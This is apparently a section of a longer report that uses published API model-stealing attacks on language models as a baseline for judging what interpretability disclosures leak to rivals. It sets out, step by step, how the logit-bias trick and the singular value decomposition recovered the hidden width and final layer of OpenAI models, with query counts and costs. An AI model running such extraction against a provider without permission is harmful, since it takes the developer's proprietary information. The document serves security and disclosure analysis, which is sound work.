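# API Model-Stealing Attacks as a Baseline for Judging What Interpretability Disclosures Leak

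## Query access, interpretability disclosures and how to compare them

Companies that build large language models usually keep the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on their own servers. Customers send text to such a closed model through an application programming interface (API), get text back, and pay by the amount. This is query access, the ability to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without seeing its weights or internal states. Someone with only query access can still work out part of a model's construction or train an imitation of it, which security researchers call model extraction or model stealing. In 2024, researchers used the ordinary paid API to recover the width of several commercial OpenAI models and the whole last layer of two of them.

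Unlike API attackers, interpretability researchers have the model's weights, and they try to explain in human terms how it gets from input to output. When they publish, they also tell competitors something about the model. How much that matters depends on what competitors could have found out anyway, which extraction attacks are one way to measure.

Suppose a developer has studied how its closed model answers simple geography questions and is considering sending the findings to a rival laboratory that already has API access. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of such findings. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found an intermediate step inside the model that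 represents Texas, along with a shortcut that runs more directly from Dallas to the answer. Anthropic published these findings. To decide whether to share its own, the developer needs to know what the rival can already learn through the API.

### One prompt through a model

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary has 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. An activation is any vector of internal values that the model computes during this process.

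After the final layer, the last position holds one vector that summarizes what the model has computed about the next token. Its length is the hidden dimension, $h$, also called the model's width. In the LLaMA models, $h$ ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, far less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The final projection layer turns this hidden vector into scores. It is a matrix $W$ with one row per token and $h$ columns, and multiplying it by the hidden vector gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $g(p)$ is the hidden vector for prompt $p$, and $z = W \cdot g(p)$ is the list of logits, the probability of token $i$ is

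$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, Austin, Sacramento and Houston, with logits of 12, 8 and 7. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these figures, for the few most likely tokens. Here they are roughly −0.02, −4.02 and −5.02. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so anyone who sees the log-probabilities of two tokens can subtract them to get the difference between their logits, which is 4 for Austin and Sacramento.

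Some APIs also offer a logit bias, a setting that lets the user add a number to a token's logit before the softmax. Adding 5 to Houston's logit raises it to 12, equal to Austin's, and each token then has a probability of just under 50%. The setting has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model's output within a permitted format, but it also lets customers move an unlikely token into the short list for which the API reports log-probabilities. When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI's API accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at a time.

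So the rival in the example sees "Austin", perhaps with a few log-probabilities. It does not see $g(p)$, $W$ or anything from the earlier layers. But every list of logits is the product of the same matrix and a vector of only $h$ numbers, and the 2024 attack used the resulting regularity in the outputs to recover $h$ and $W$.

### What interpretability work can disclose

A single neuron in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that they associate with a recognisable concept, such as Texas. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. Its list of feature vectors is called a dictionary. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the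 companion methods paper to the Haiku study, used a related tool called the cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activations at each layer and learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.

From work of this kind a developer has several rather different things it could hand over.

An interpretability disclosure could share a method. For example, Ameisen and colleagues published guidance on building their transcoder, details of how they prune their diagrams, and code for the interface they use to read them. A rival can apply all of this to its own models, but none of it includes any of Haiku's weights.

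Written feature descriptions are labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital", usually with sample text that activates the feature. A reader can learn from them that the model represents something internally, but not where.

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. For the Dallas prompt, the simplified version runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". The graphs behind these simplified versions often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after pruning.

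Dictionary vectors are feature directions written in the model's internal coordinates. A vector that describes a direction in the model's main internal state has $h$ entries, so anyone who receives even one can find the hidden dimension by counting its entries.

When a developer discloses live activations, it runs prompts the recipient chooses and returns the internal vectors. The vector at the last position of the last layer is $g(p)$, the input to $W$ that an API normally hides.

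The order runs roughly from material that reveals little about the particular model to material taken directly from it. The descriptions and diagrams only approximate what the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues drew their graphs from a "replacement model", in which features replace the MLP neurons, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". An ordinary customer cannot run that test, because it requires changing the model's internal activations while it runs.

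### What a rival may want

A developer worried about leakage should say what it fears a rival will obtain. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) lists several goals of attackers, including inferring a model's architecture, recovering its exact parameters, replicating its functionality and reconstructing its training data. The last is mainly a danger to privacy. For a competitor, the first three amount to wanting facts about the model, a copy of its weights, or a copy of its abilities.

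A model's hidden dimension is a single integer, but it often correlates with the total parameter count, which developers tend to keep secret. Another small fact is that Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, but the commercial use of knowing this is less obvious.

The most ambitious aim is an exact copy of the weights, which nobody can recover from outputs alone. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explained why for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying everything that enters a unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $c$ doesn't change the network's behaviour, and neither does reordering the units within a layer.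 Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and queries can at best narrow the search to those sets. The realistic version of the goal is functional equivalence, a copy whose output matches the original's on every possible input.

Extracting even a small network through queries can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks of width $3k$ that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values an input can have. For image pixels $p$ is 256, so a network only 30 units wide would need about $10^{24}$ queries. They designed these networks to be hard to extract, with a non-zero output on only a tiny fraction of inputs, so the result shows that no efficient method can work on every network, but not that commercial language models are equally hard. For those models the obstacle is more practical. Carlini and colleagues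 recovered one layer and saw no obvious way to recover the next, because the operations between layers are not linear. In a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, that layer's matrix $W$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns and holds about 131 million of the weights, or 2%.

A rival that wants a model's abilities does not need its weights. It can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The new model can differ from the original in size and design, as long as it can do the same tasks.

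Two measures of success go with these aims. Accuracy is how well the copied model performs the task, and fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the original's, mistakes included. Jagielski and colleagues defined both as probabilities. With $O$ for the original and $\hat{O}$ for the copy, they are

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D_F}\left[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\right], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\right].$$

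Here $D_F$ and $D_A$ are the sets of inputs used to test the copy, $y$ is the correct answer, and $S$ is a rule for deciding whether two outputs agree. In their experiments, two outputs agreed if both models ranked the same answer first.

Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A copy that gives the same 100 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that answers every question correctly has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity, because it doesn't reproduce the original's ten errors. A company that wants to sell a competing service would prefer the more accurate copy. Someone looking for inputs that fool the original would prefer the more faithful copy, because an attack that works on it is more likely to work on the original. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

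A fidelity figure means little without its test inputs and its definition of agreement. In a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP neurons with transcoder features and measured fidelity as how often the substitute predicted the same next token as the original, which was 50% on a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and prompts on which it was more than 80% confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on everyday text. The substitute also still uses the original's attention layers, so a rival who received only the transcoder would not have a model that matches the original half the time.

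### Marginal leakage

The comparison between a disclosure and query access has a formula, which Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, proposed in a review of 25 studies. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey paper in computer security.) The studies concern attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, for instance a list of which facts about a loan applicant counted most towards a refusal. The reviewers argue that the right baseline for such an attack is the same attacker without the explanation:

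$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

$A$ is the attack and $M$ measures its success, with higher values better. In both terms, the attacker has the model's outputs $o$, some auxiliary knowledge $K$ and a query budget $Q$. Only the first term includes the explanation $e$, so the difference between the terms is what the explanation contributed. If $M$ measures an error, the sign flips. For the two laboratories, this difference is the marginal leakage, or what a disclosure adds to a rival's results when the rival's query access, background knowledge and budget stay the same.

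Oksuz and colleagues leave $M$ open on purpose, and for model extraction they offer two practical readings. One is the fidelity gained at a fixed budget. If 1,000 queries produce a copy that agrees with the original 80% of the time, and the same 1,000 queries plus the disclosure produce one that agrees 86% of the time, the marginal leakage is six percentage points. The other is the number of queries saved at a fixed fidelity. If the rival now reaches 80% after 600 queries, the disclosure has saved it 400. (These figures are invented.)

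The same disclosure can look very different when measured by the fidelity it adds and by the queries it saves. Imitations tend to improve quickly at first and slowly later. At the slow stage, a disclosure might raise fidelity only from 95% to 95.5% yet halve the number of queries the rival needs, because the last few points take the most queries. If the rival could never reach the chosen fidelity from outputs alone, the saving has no finite value. A developer who reports only one of the two numbers can make a disclosure look more harmless than it is.

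The formula applies to interpretability disclosures with some adjustment. Most of the explanations in the review arrive one at a time in replies to queries, whereas a developer releases a whole dictionary at once. Oksuz and colleagues account for this by including released artifacts among the ways an attacker can obtain an explanation, and they note that query limits cannot restrict access to an artifact after its release. Their evidence transfers less well than the formula because it comes mostly from image and tabular classifiers, and they describe the coverage of language models as sparse.

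The second term, the one without the disclosure, also matters a good deal. It represents the query baseline, which is what a given rival can learn or copy through query access alone, at a stated date, cost and risk of detection. The rival matters because $K$ differs so much between rivals. A laboratory that trains large models and has its own interpretability team may learn little from a description of a method that would teach a small company a lot. The date matters because APIs change. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google altered their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, which lowered the baseline. Because marginal leakage is a difference, a developer that restricts its API raises the marginal leakage of its later disclosures, so the same disclosure about a model's width now counts for more than it did before the change.

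For a single fact, the measure $M$ can be a crude one-or-zero score for whether the rival has the fact. What matters then is how much effort the rival would have needed to learn it without the disclosure. Some facts take almost no effort. If the developer discloses that its model can name the capital of the state in which a given city lies, the marginal leakage is zero, because the rival can type in Dallas, then Oakland, and read the answers.

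An attacker can recover other facts by paying for API queries. Carlini and colleagues spent about $1 on queries to find that the hidden dimension of OpenAI's ada model is 1,024, which the company had never confirmed. Finding the hidden dimension of a version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost them about $800. If OpenAI had announced these dimensions at the time, a rival able to run the attack would have saved that money and some effort. A rival with a smaller budget, or one that did not know the method, would have learned the dimensions only from the announcement.

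Some facts about a model seem impossible to learn from queries. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. A rival that relied on that reply would have misunderstood how the model adds. It might do better by studying the pattern of Haiku's errors on harder sums, or by examining a model of its own and guessing that Haiku works the same way. But no published method would let it confirm the guess, so the disclosure supplies nearly everything the rival would know about how Haiku adds.

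The last disclosure is not necessarily the dangerous one. Knowing how Haiku adds brings a rival no closer to Haiku's weights, and it hardly helps the rival build a model that can add, since the rival surely has one already. The marginal leakage is high if the rival wants facts about Haiku, but probably close to zero if it wants abilities. Each estimate of leakage therefore has to name the goal as well as the rival and the date, because a single figure would hide this difference.

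### The precedent of marginal risk

People who argue about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have long reasoned this way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They called this increase the marginal risk. If an open model produces accurate information about dangerous pathogens that is also on Wikipedia, it only duplicates an existing risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness, identified the same idea as a key lesson of an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others.

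Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for such an assessment. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences against that risk, presents evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analyses show that comparison with a baseline does not always find the added risk to be low. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce.

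The steps carry over fairly directly to a disclosure about a model's internals. The threat is defined by a particular rival and its goal, and the existing risk is what that rival could already learn by querying the API. Kapoor and colleagues mention API access to a closed model as a possible baseline, and they warn against assuming that closed access is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. Later defences offer less protection here, because a developer can tighten its API but cannot take back a dictionary that a rival has already copied.

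Marginal risk concerns harm to the public, while marginal leakage concerns what a competitor learns, so a disclosure could score high on one and low on the other. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or account for the downsides of withholding the model. Marginal leakage has the same limitation, so a developer who finds it to be low still needs a separate argument for sharing with a rival.

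## Recovering the hidden dimension and final layer from API outputs

Part of the query baseline has a known price. In March 2024, two teams published nearly the same method for finding a commercial language model's hidden dimension and, up to an unknown factor, its final projection layer, using only ordinary API calls. Carlini and colleagues thought of it in 2020 but, by their own account, saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, arrived at it at about the same time but were more interested in helping outsiders check up on model providers.

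Both teams worked with the APIs of early 2024. Most commercial providers have since restricted the settings the method relies on, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### How the width shows in the outputs

Take an invented model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Its final projection layer has one row per token:

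$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3). Multiplying $W$ by each of them gives three lists of logits:

$$(1, 2, 3, 0), \qquad (3, 1, 4, 5), \qquad (4, 3, 7, 5).$$

The third list is the sum of the first two, so the third prompt added nothing new. A customer could notice this from the lists alone, without knowing $W$ or the hidden vectors.

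These hidden vectors make the pattern easy to spot, but any others would also produce a pattern. For example, the hidden vector (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), which equal −0.2 times the first list plus 0.4 times the second. Every list has four entries but depends on only two numbers, so once the customer has two independent lists, every later one is a combination of them. The customer can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

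A real model works the same way with larger numbers. The attacker sends $n$ different prompts and places the resulting logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix whose columns are the $n$ hidden vectors, then

$$Q = W H.$$

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and a product never has a higher rank than either of its factors. $W$ has only $h$ columns, so the rank of $Q$ is at most $h$. It is exactly $h$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which requires at least $h$ prompts. Carlini and colleagues thought this condition very unlikely to fail once the attacker had sent enough prompts. It would fail only if the hidden vectors for all prompts lay in a space of fewer than $h$ dimensions, or if some column of $W$ were a weighted sum of the others. An attacker can therefore find $h$ by adding prompts until the rank of $Q$ stops rising.

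However, computers round their numbers, and after rounding no logit vector is an exact combination of the others. Both teams handled this with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent patterns and gives each one a singular value that measures its strength. For the three lists above, the singular values are about 12.48, 2.86 and 0. If a rounding error turned the 7 in the third list into 7.01, the last value would rise to about 0.003. The rank would then technically be three, but the second singular value would still be about 800 times the third, while the first is only about four times the second. The attacker looks for the largest drop, measured as the ratio between neighbouring values, and counts the values above that drop.

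Carlini and colleagues illustrated this with Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden dimension is 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, so counting them did not reveal the hidden dimension. Beyond 2,048, extra prompts added only tiny singular values.

The attacker can find the width without logits for the whole vocabulary. Any selection of more than $h$ tokens will normally give the same count, just as three of the four tokens would be enough in the invented model. Finding the width therefore takes far fewer logits than recovering the layer.

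### Recovering the layer up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition also yields the final layer, in a scrambled form. It writes the logit matrix as $Q = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, $U$ holds the corresponding patterns across tokens, and $V$ records how strongly each pattern figures in each prompt. After discarding the tiny singular values, the attacker has a matrix $U\Sigma$ with one row per token and $h$ columns, the same shape as $W$. Multiplying both expressions for $Q$ by $V$ shows how the two are related:

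$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = W G, \qquad \text{where } G = HV.$$

The attacker can compute $U\Sigma$, which equals $W \cdot G$. But $G$ is an $h \times h$ matrix that depends on the hidden vectors in $H$, which the API does not return.

In the invented model, one possible $G$ is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

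A second model with this matrix as its final layer would produce exactly the same logits if its hidden vectors for the first two prompts were (−1, 2) and (2, 1) instead of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The customer cannot tell which of the two models is behind the API.

The scrambling preserves some relations between tokens, but not lengths or angles. In both $W$ and $WG$, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. But the first two rows of $W$ are at right angles and those of $WG$ are not, so an attacker who used angles to judge which tokens the model treats as similar could be misled.

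More queries would not remove the ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover $W$ exactly from a transformer's outputs, because the earlier layers can always compensate for a change to the last one. In a simplified transformer with no normalization, one can multiply everything the layers write into the hidden vector by an invertible matrix $S$, and undo the multiplication wherever a later layer, including $W$, reads from it. This changes weights throughout the model but leaves its outputs identical. The argument resembles the earlier one about rescaling ReLU units.

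In nearly all current models, a normalization layer limits this freedom by rescaling the hidden vector to a standard length just before the final projection. The compensating trick then works only for matrices that leave lengths unchanged, which are the orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections). Specifying one takes roughly $h^2/2$ numbers instead of $h^2$, so in principle an attacker can remove about half of the uncertainty in $G$.

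In a normalized model, the final hidden vectors have equal length, so they lie on a sphere. The final layer $W$ stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits all lie on its surface. An attacker who works out the ellipsoid's shape knows how $W$ stretched the sphere, but not how the sphere was rotated beforehand.

Carlini and colleagues got this to work on Pythia-14M, a model with about 14 million parameters, but the method scales badly. For a model of width $h$, it needs $\binom{h+1}{2} + (h+1)$ logit vectors. At a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million, compared with slightly more than 4,096 for the basic attack. The computing time can grow with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) improved the fitting step and recovered the ellipsoid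 of a one-million-parameter model with a width of 64. They still judged the approach infeasible for production-scale models with any known method.

Carlini and colleagues suggested, but did not try, another possible route that relies on how companies store large models. To save memory, providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits it to a small set of values. Of the infinitely many matrices $W \cdot G$, only the true one should have all its entries in that set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, but Carlini and colleagues noted that cases that arise in practice may be easier.

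### From five log-probabilities to a full list of logits

The attack described so far assumes the attacker can read complete lists of logits, but neither team knew of a production API that returned them. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, and an attacker could combine the two features to recover the complete list.

The attacker first sends the prompt with no bias and notes the most likely token, which serves as a reference, $R$. The attacker then sends the same prompt again with a large bias $B$ on four other tokens. Those four rise into the top five, and the reference token, still the strongest of the unbiased ones, takes the remaining place. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back for one of the four tokens and for the reference, then

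$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_R$ are the original logits. The quantity that softmax subtracts from every logit cancels here, as it did for Austin and Sacramento.

In the earlier example about the capital of Texas, "Austin" had a logit of 12. Suppose "turnip" has a logit of −8, far outside the top five. Adding a bias of 25 raises it to 17, and the API now returns log-probabilities of about −0.007 for "turnip" and −5.007 for "Austin". Subtracting the bias from their difference of 5 gives −20, the original logit of "turnip" minus that of "Austin".

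The attacker repeats this for every group of four tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one complete list takes 25,000 calls. Recovering the final layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 lists, or about 102 million calls. Finding only the hidden dimension takes about 4.2 million calls, because each list needs to cover only about 4,096 tokens, which takes about 1,024 calls.

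Log-probabilities reveal only differences between logits, which has a small effect on the recovered layer. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes this effect formally. The attacker obtains $W$ with a common row subtracted from every row, and then multiplied by $G$. The common row contains only $h$ unknown numbers, compared with $h^2$ in $G$. In the invented model, subtracting the first row of $W$ from all four rows leaves a matrix that still has rank two, so the attacker recovers the same width.

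Both teams ran into practical problems that don't appear in the algebra. In theory, the attacker can do without a reference token and learn five logits per call instead of four. But the calculation then subtracts nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues tested both versions, the one with a reference token recovered logits to 23 bits of precision and used a quarter of a call per logit. The version without one reached only 11.5 bits and used 0.64 of a call per logit because it had to repeat many calls.

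Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, with slightly different results. Mixing answers from different copies would make a list of logits inaccurate, so they left two tokens unbiased in each call and used the difference between those tokens' logits to identify which copy had produced the answer. This left room for only three new tokens per call. They estimated that with four copies, a full list would take about 133,000 calls on average instead of 25,000.

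Carlini and colleagues also found a cheaper method. Providers charge by the token, and every call to gpt-3.5-turbo carried seven tokens of overhead in addition to one input token and one output token, so the basic method used nine tokens to learn four logits. In the cheaper method, they biased one token so heavily that the model kept repeating it, and gave four other tokens a slightly smaller bias. Each repetition added a token to the text, which produced a new hidden vector, and the API again reported the log-probabilities of the four tokens. With ten repetitions, a single call would use 18 tokens and yield 40 logits.

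The attack depended on the provider offering a logit bias. Anthropic's API did not have one, and Carlini and colleagues found that it was not vulnerable. So in early 2024, the baseline for what queries could reveal about a model's width differed between companies because of a minor design choice.

### Tests on open models

To check the method, Carlini and colleagues first ran it on six models whose weights are public, reading the logits directly instead of using the logit-bias step. They recovered the exact widths of Pythia-6.9B (4,096), LLaMA 7B (4,096) and LLaMA 65B (8,192). Their estimates were one too low for GPT-2 XL (1,599 instead of 1,600) and Pythia-1.4B (2,047 instead of 2,048). They attribute the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to its type of normalization.

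The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has a nominal width of 768, but the attack gave 757. The model's final hidden vectors, collected directly from inside the model for 10,000 queries, varied in only 757 independent directions at its default numerical precision. The other directions appeared when the model ran at a higher precision, but they were much weaker. The attack had correctly measured the number of dimensions the model effectively uses, which here is smaller than the number in its specification. An attacker with only API access cannot tell whether the two numbers differ, although GPT-2 Small was the only one of the six models with a gap of more than one.

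Storing the weights at lower precision did not hide LLaMA 7B's width. The attack recovered the same width, after the same number of queries, with the weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits.

Checking the recovered layer is harder because the attacker obtains $W \cdot G$, not $W$. Carlini and colleagues used the true weights to find the matrix that best aligned their result with $W$. After alignment, the root-mean-square error per weight ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized model. The alignment can't explain such close agreement, since it adjusts only $h^2$ numbers to fit a matrix with many times more. But a real attacker couldn't do this alignment without the true weights, so the small errors show that the attack recovers $W \cdot G$ precisely but don't show that an attacker could get $W$ from it.

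### The results for OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their production models, and only OpenAI gave it in advance. They attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimension they found for each was exactly right.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
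|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not extracted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not extracted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not extracted) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had by then retired them. They also deleted the data they had collected. In *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, Carlini said that only he and OpenAI's current and former employees know the size of GPT-3.5.

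Carlini and his coauthors are not entirely consistent about which final layers they extracted. In the main text they write that both attacks worked on all five models, and in the interview Carlini said that they had stolen the last layer of GPT-3.5. But in their table of results they state that they did not run the layer attack on babbage-002 or either gpt-3.5-turbo model, to protect the weights. The abstract is consistent with the table, since it gives only an estimated cost for extracting the gpt-3.5-turbo layer. It is safer to assume that they extracted only two layers, those of ada and babbage. After alignment with the true weights, the error for both was below 0.0007, about the same as for GPT-2 XL.

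"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also uses the same data to infer which type of normalization ada and babbage use. The two common types are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Only LayerNorm shifts the hidden vector so that its entries average zero, which removes one dimension. The model usually adds a fixed vector afterward, which hides the loss. Subtracting the average logit vector from all the others cancels that fixed vector, so the count of large singular values drops by one if the model uses LayerNorm. The count dropped for both ada and babbage, which indicates that they use LayerNorm. The researchers could not run the test on the gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had deleted the data before they thought of it.

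The attack was harder than its low price may suggest. Finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries, and recovering the final layer would take an estimated 400 million at most. At 100 queries a second, that is about five days for the width and 46 days for the layer. An attacker without permission would have to stay within the provider's rate limits or spread the traffic over many accounts, and avoid notice while sending millions of requests with unusual logit biases. The published costs cover only the tokens, so they are closer to a lower bound on what a rival would have had to spend.

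### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had not agreed to withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they published an estimate. They first checked their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, where the singular values dropped exactly at each model's width. They then collected nearly 6,000 lists of token probabilities from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024, and found the drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th singular value.

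They suggested that the true width was 4,096 rather than the measured value, for two reasons. First, the widths of language models are traditionally powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measured value. Second, errors in the data could only raise the count, because a corrupted list is unlikely to be a combination of the correct ones and so adds a dimension. If 504 of their lists were corrupted, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

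The point about errors is sound, and it supports a fairly firm upper limit of about 4,650 on the hidden dimension. The case for 4,096 is weaker because it requires between 504 and 554 corrupted lists, roughly 9% of the data, and Finlayson and colleagues offer no separate evidence that so many were corrupted. Developers also don't always choose powers of two. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656.

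Ellis and colleagues use a looser rule in their own work, rounding their estimates to the nearest multiple of 128. One such multiple, 4,608, falls within the range that Finlayson and colleagues observed and would require hardly any corrupted lists. The published evidence is not enough to choose between 4,608 and 4,096. The widths that OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues might have helped, but they remain secret and belong to different versions of the model.

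Finlayson and colleagues then used the width to estimate the model's size. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around seven billion parameters, and models that are much narrower or wider than usual for their size often perform worse, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number. But they noted that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. In that case, a rival would perhaps have learned roughly what the model cost to run, but not how large it was.

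### What the recovered layer is worth

Suppose, for the sake of a round figure, that a model has a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and seven billion parameters. Its final layer contains

$$100{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 410 \text{ million}$$

numbers, or about 6% of the model. The unknown matrix $G$ accounts for $4{,}096^2$, or 16.8 million of them, so the attack determines roughly 96% of the layer. The share of the model is larger than the 2% for LLaMA 7B because the vocabulary is about three times the size.

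The final layer is of little use by itself, even though it makes up 6% of the model. It converts hidden vectors into logits, and a rival would need the other 94% of the model to produce suitable hidden vectors. The rival could not expect sensible answers from attaching the layer to its own model either, because that model's hidden vectors encode information differently.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there appear to be "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer. In the interview, Carlini called it probably the least interesting layer in the model and said he did not know what anyone would do with it. They cared more about the precedent, since this was the first time anyone had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer. They also suggested that the layer might strengthen other attacks on the same model, and that an attacker who watched it for changes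 might learn how the provider's fine-tuning service works. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does.

Finlayson and colleagues found that the layer is useful even in its scrambled form. Once an attacker has collected enough complete lists of logits, later ones take far fewer calls. Suppose a customer of the invented model sends a new prompt and learns only that the first two logits are 2 and 3. The only combination of the first two lists that matches is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the remaining logits must be 5 and 1. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, they estimated that this shortcut would reduce the calls needed for a complete list from 20,000 to about 800. Complete lists help train an imitation of the model, so the layer could save a rival money on that separate attack.

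They also showed that the set of logits a model can produce works as a signature. They took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M and tried to reproduce it by combining outputs from each checkpoint in turn. Only the checkpoint that had produced it gave a match, and even those immediately before and after it failed. A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the logits for a prompt change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model, whereas a new signature suggests that it has retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, at least if the company had not modified the model.

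Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor fully recover the final layer's parameters or improve its own model. They acknowledged that cheaper access to complete outputs could help people copy a model, but they regarded this as an existing threat that their method only made more efficient. They concluded that the benefits for accountability outweighed the harm to developers and that providers did not need to change their APIs.

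## What logit-based extraction can still recover after API restrictions

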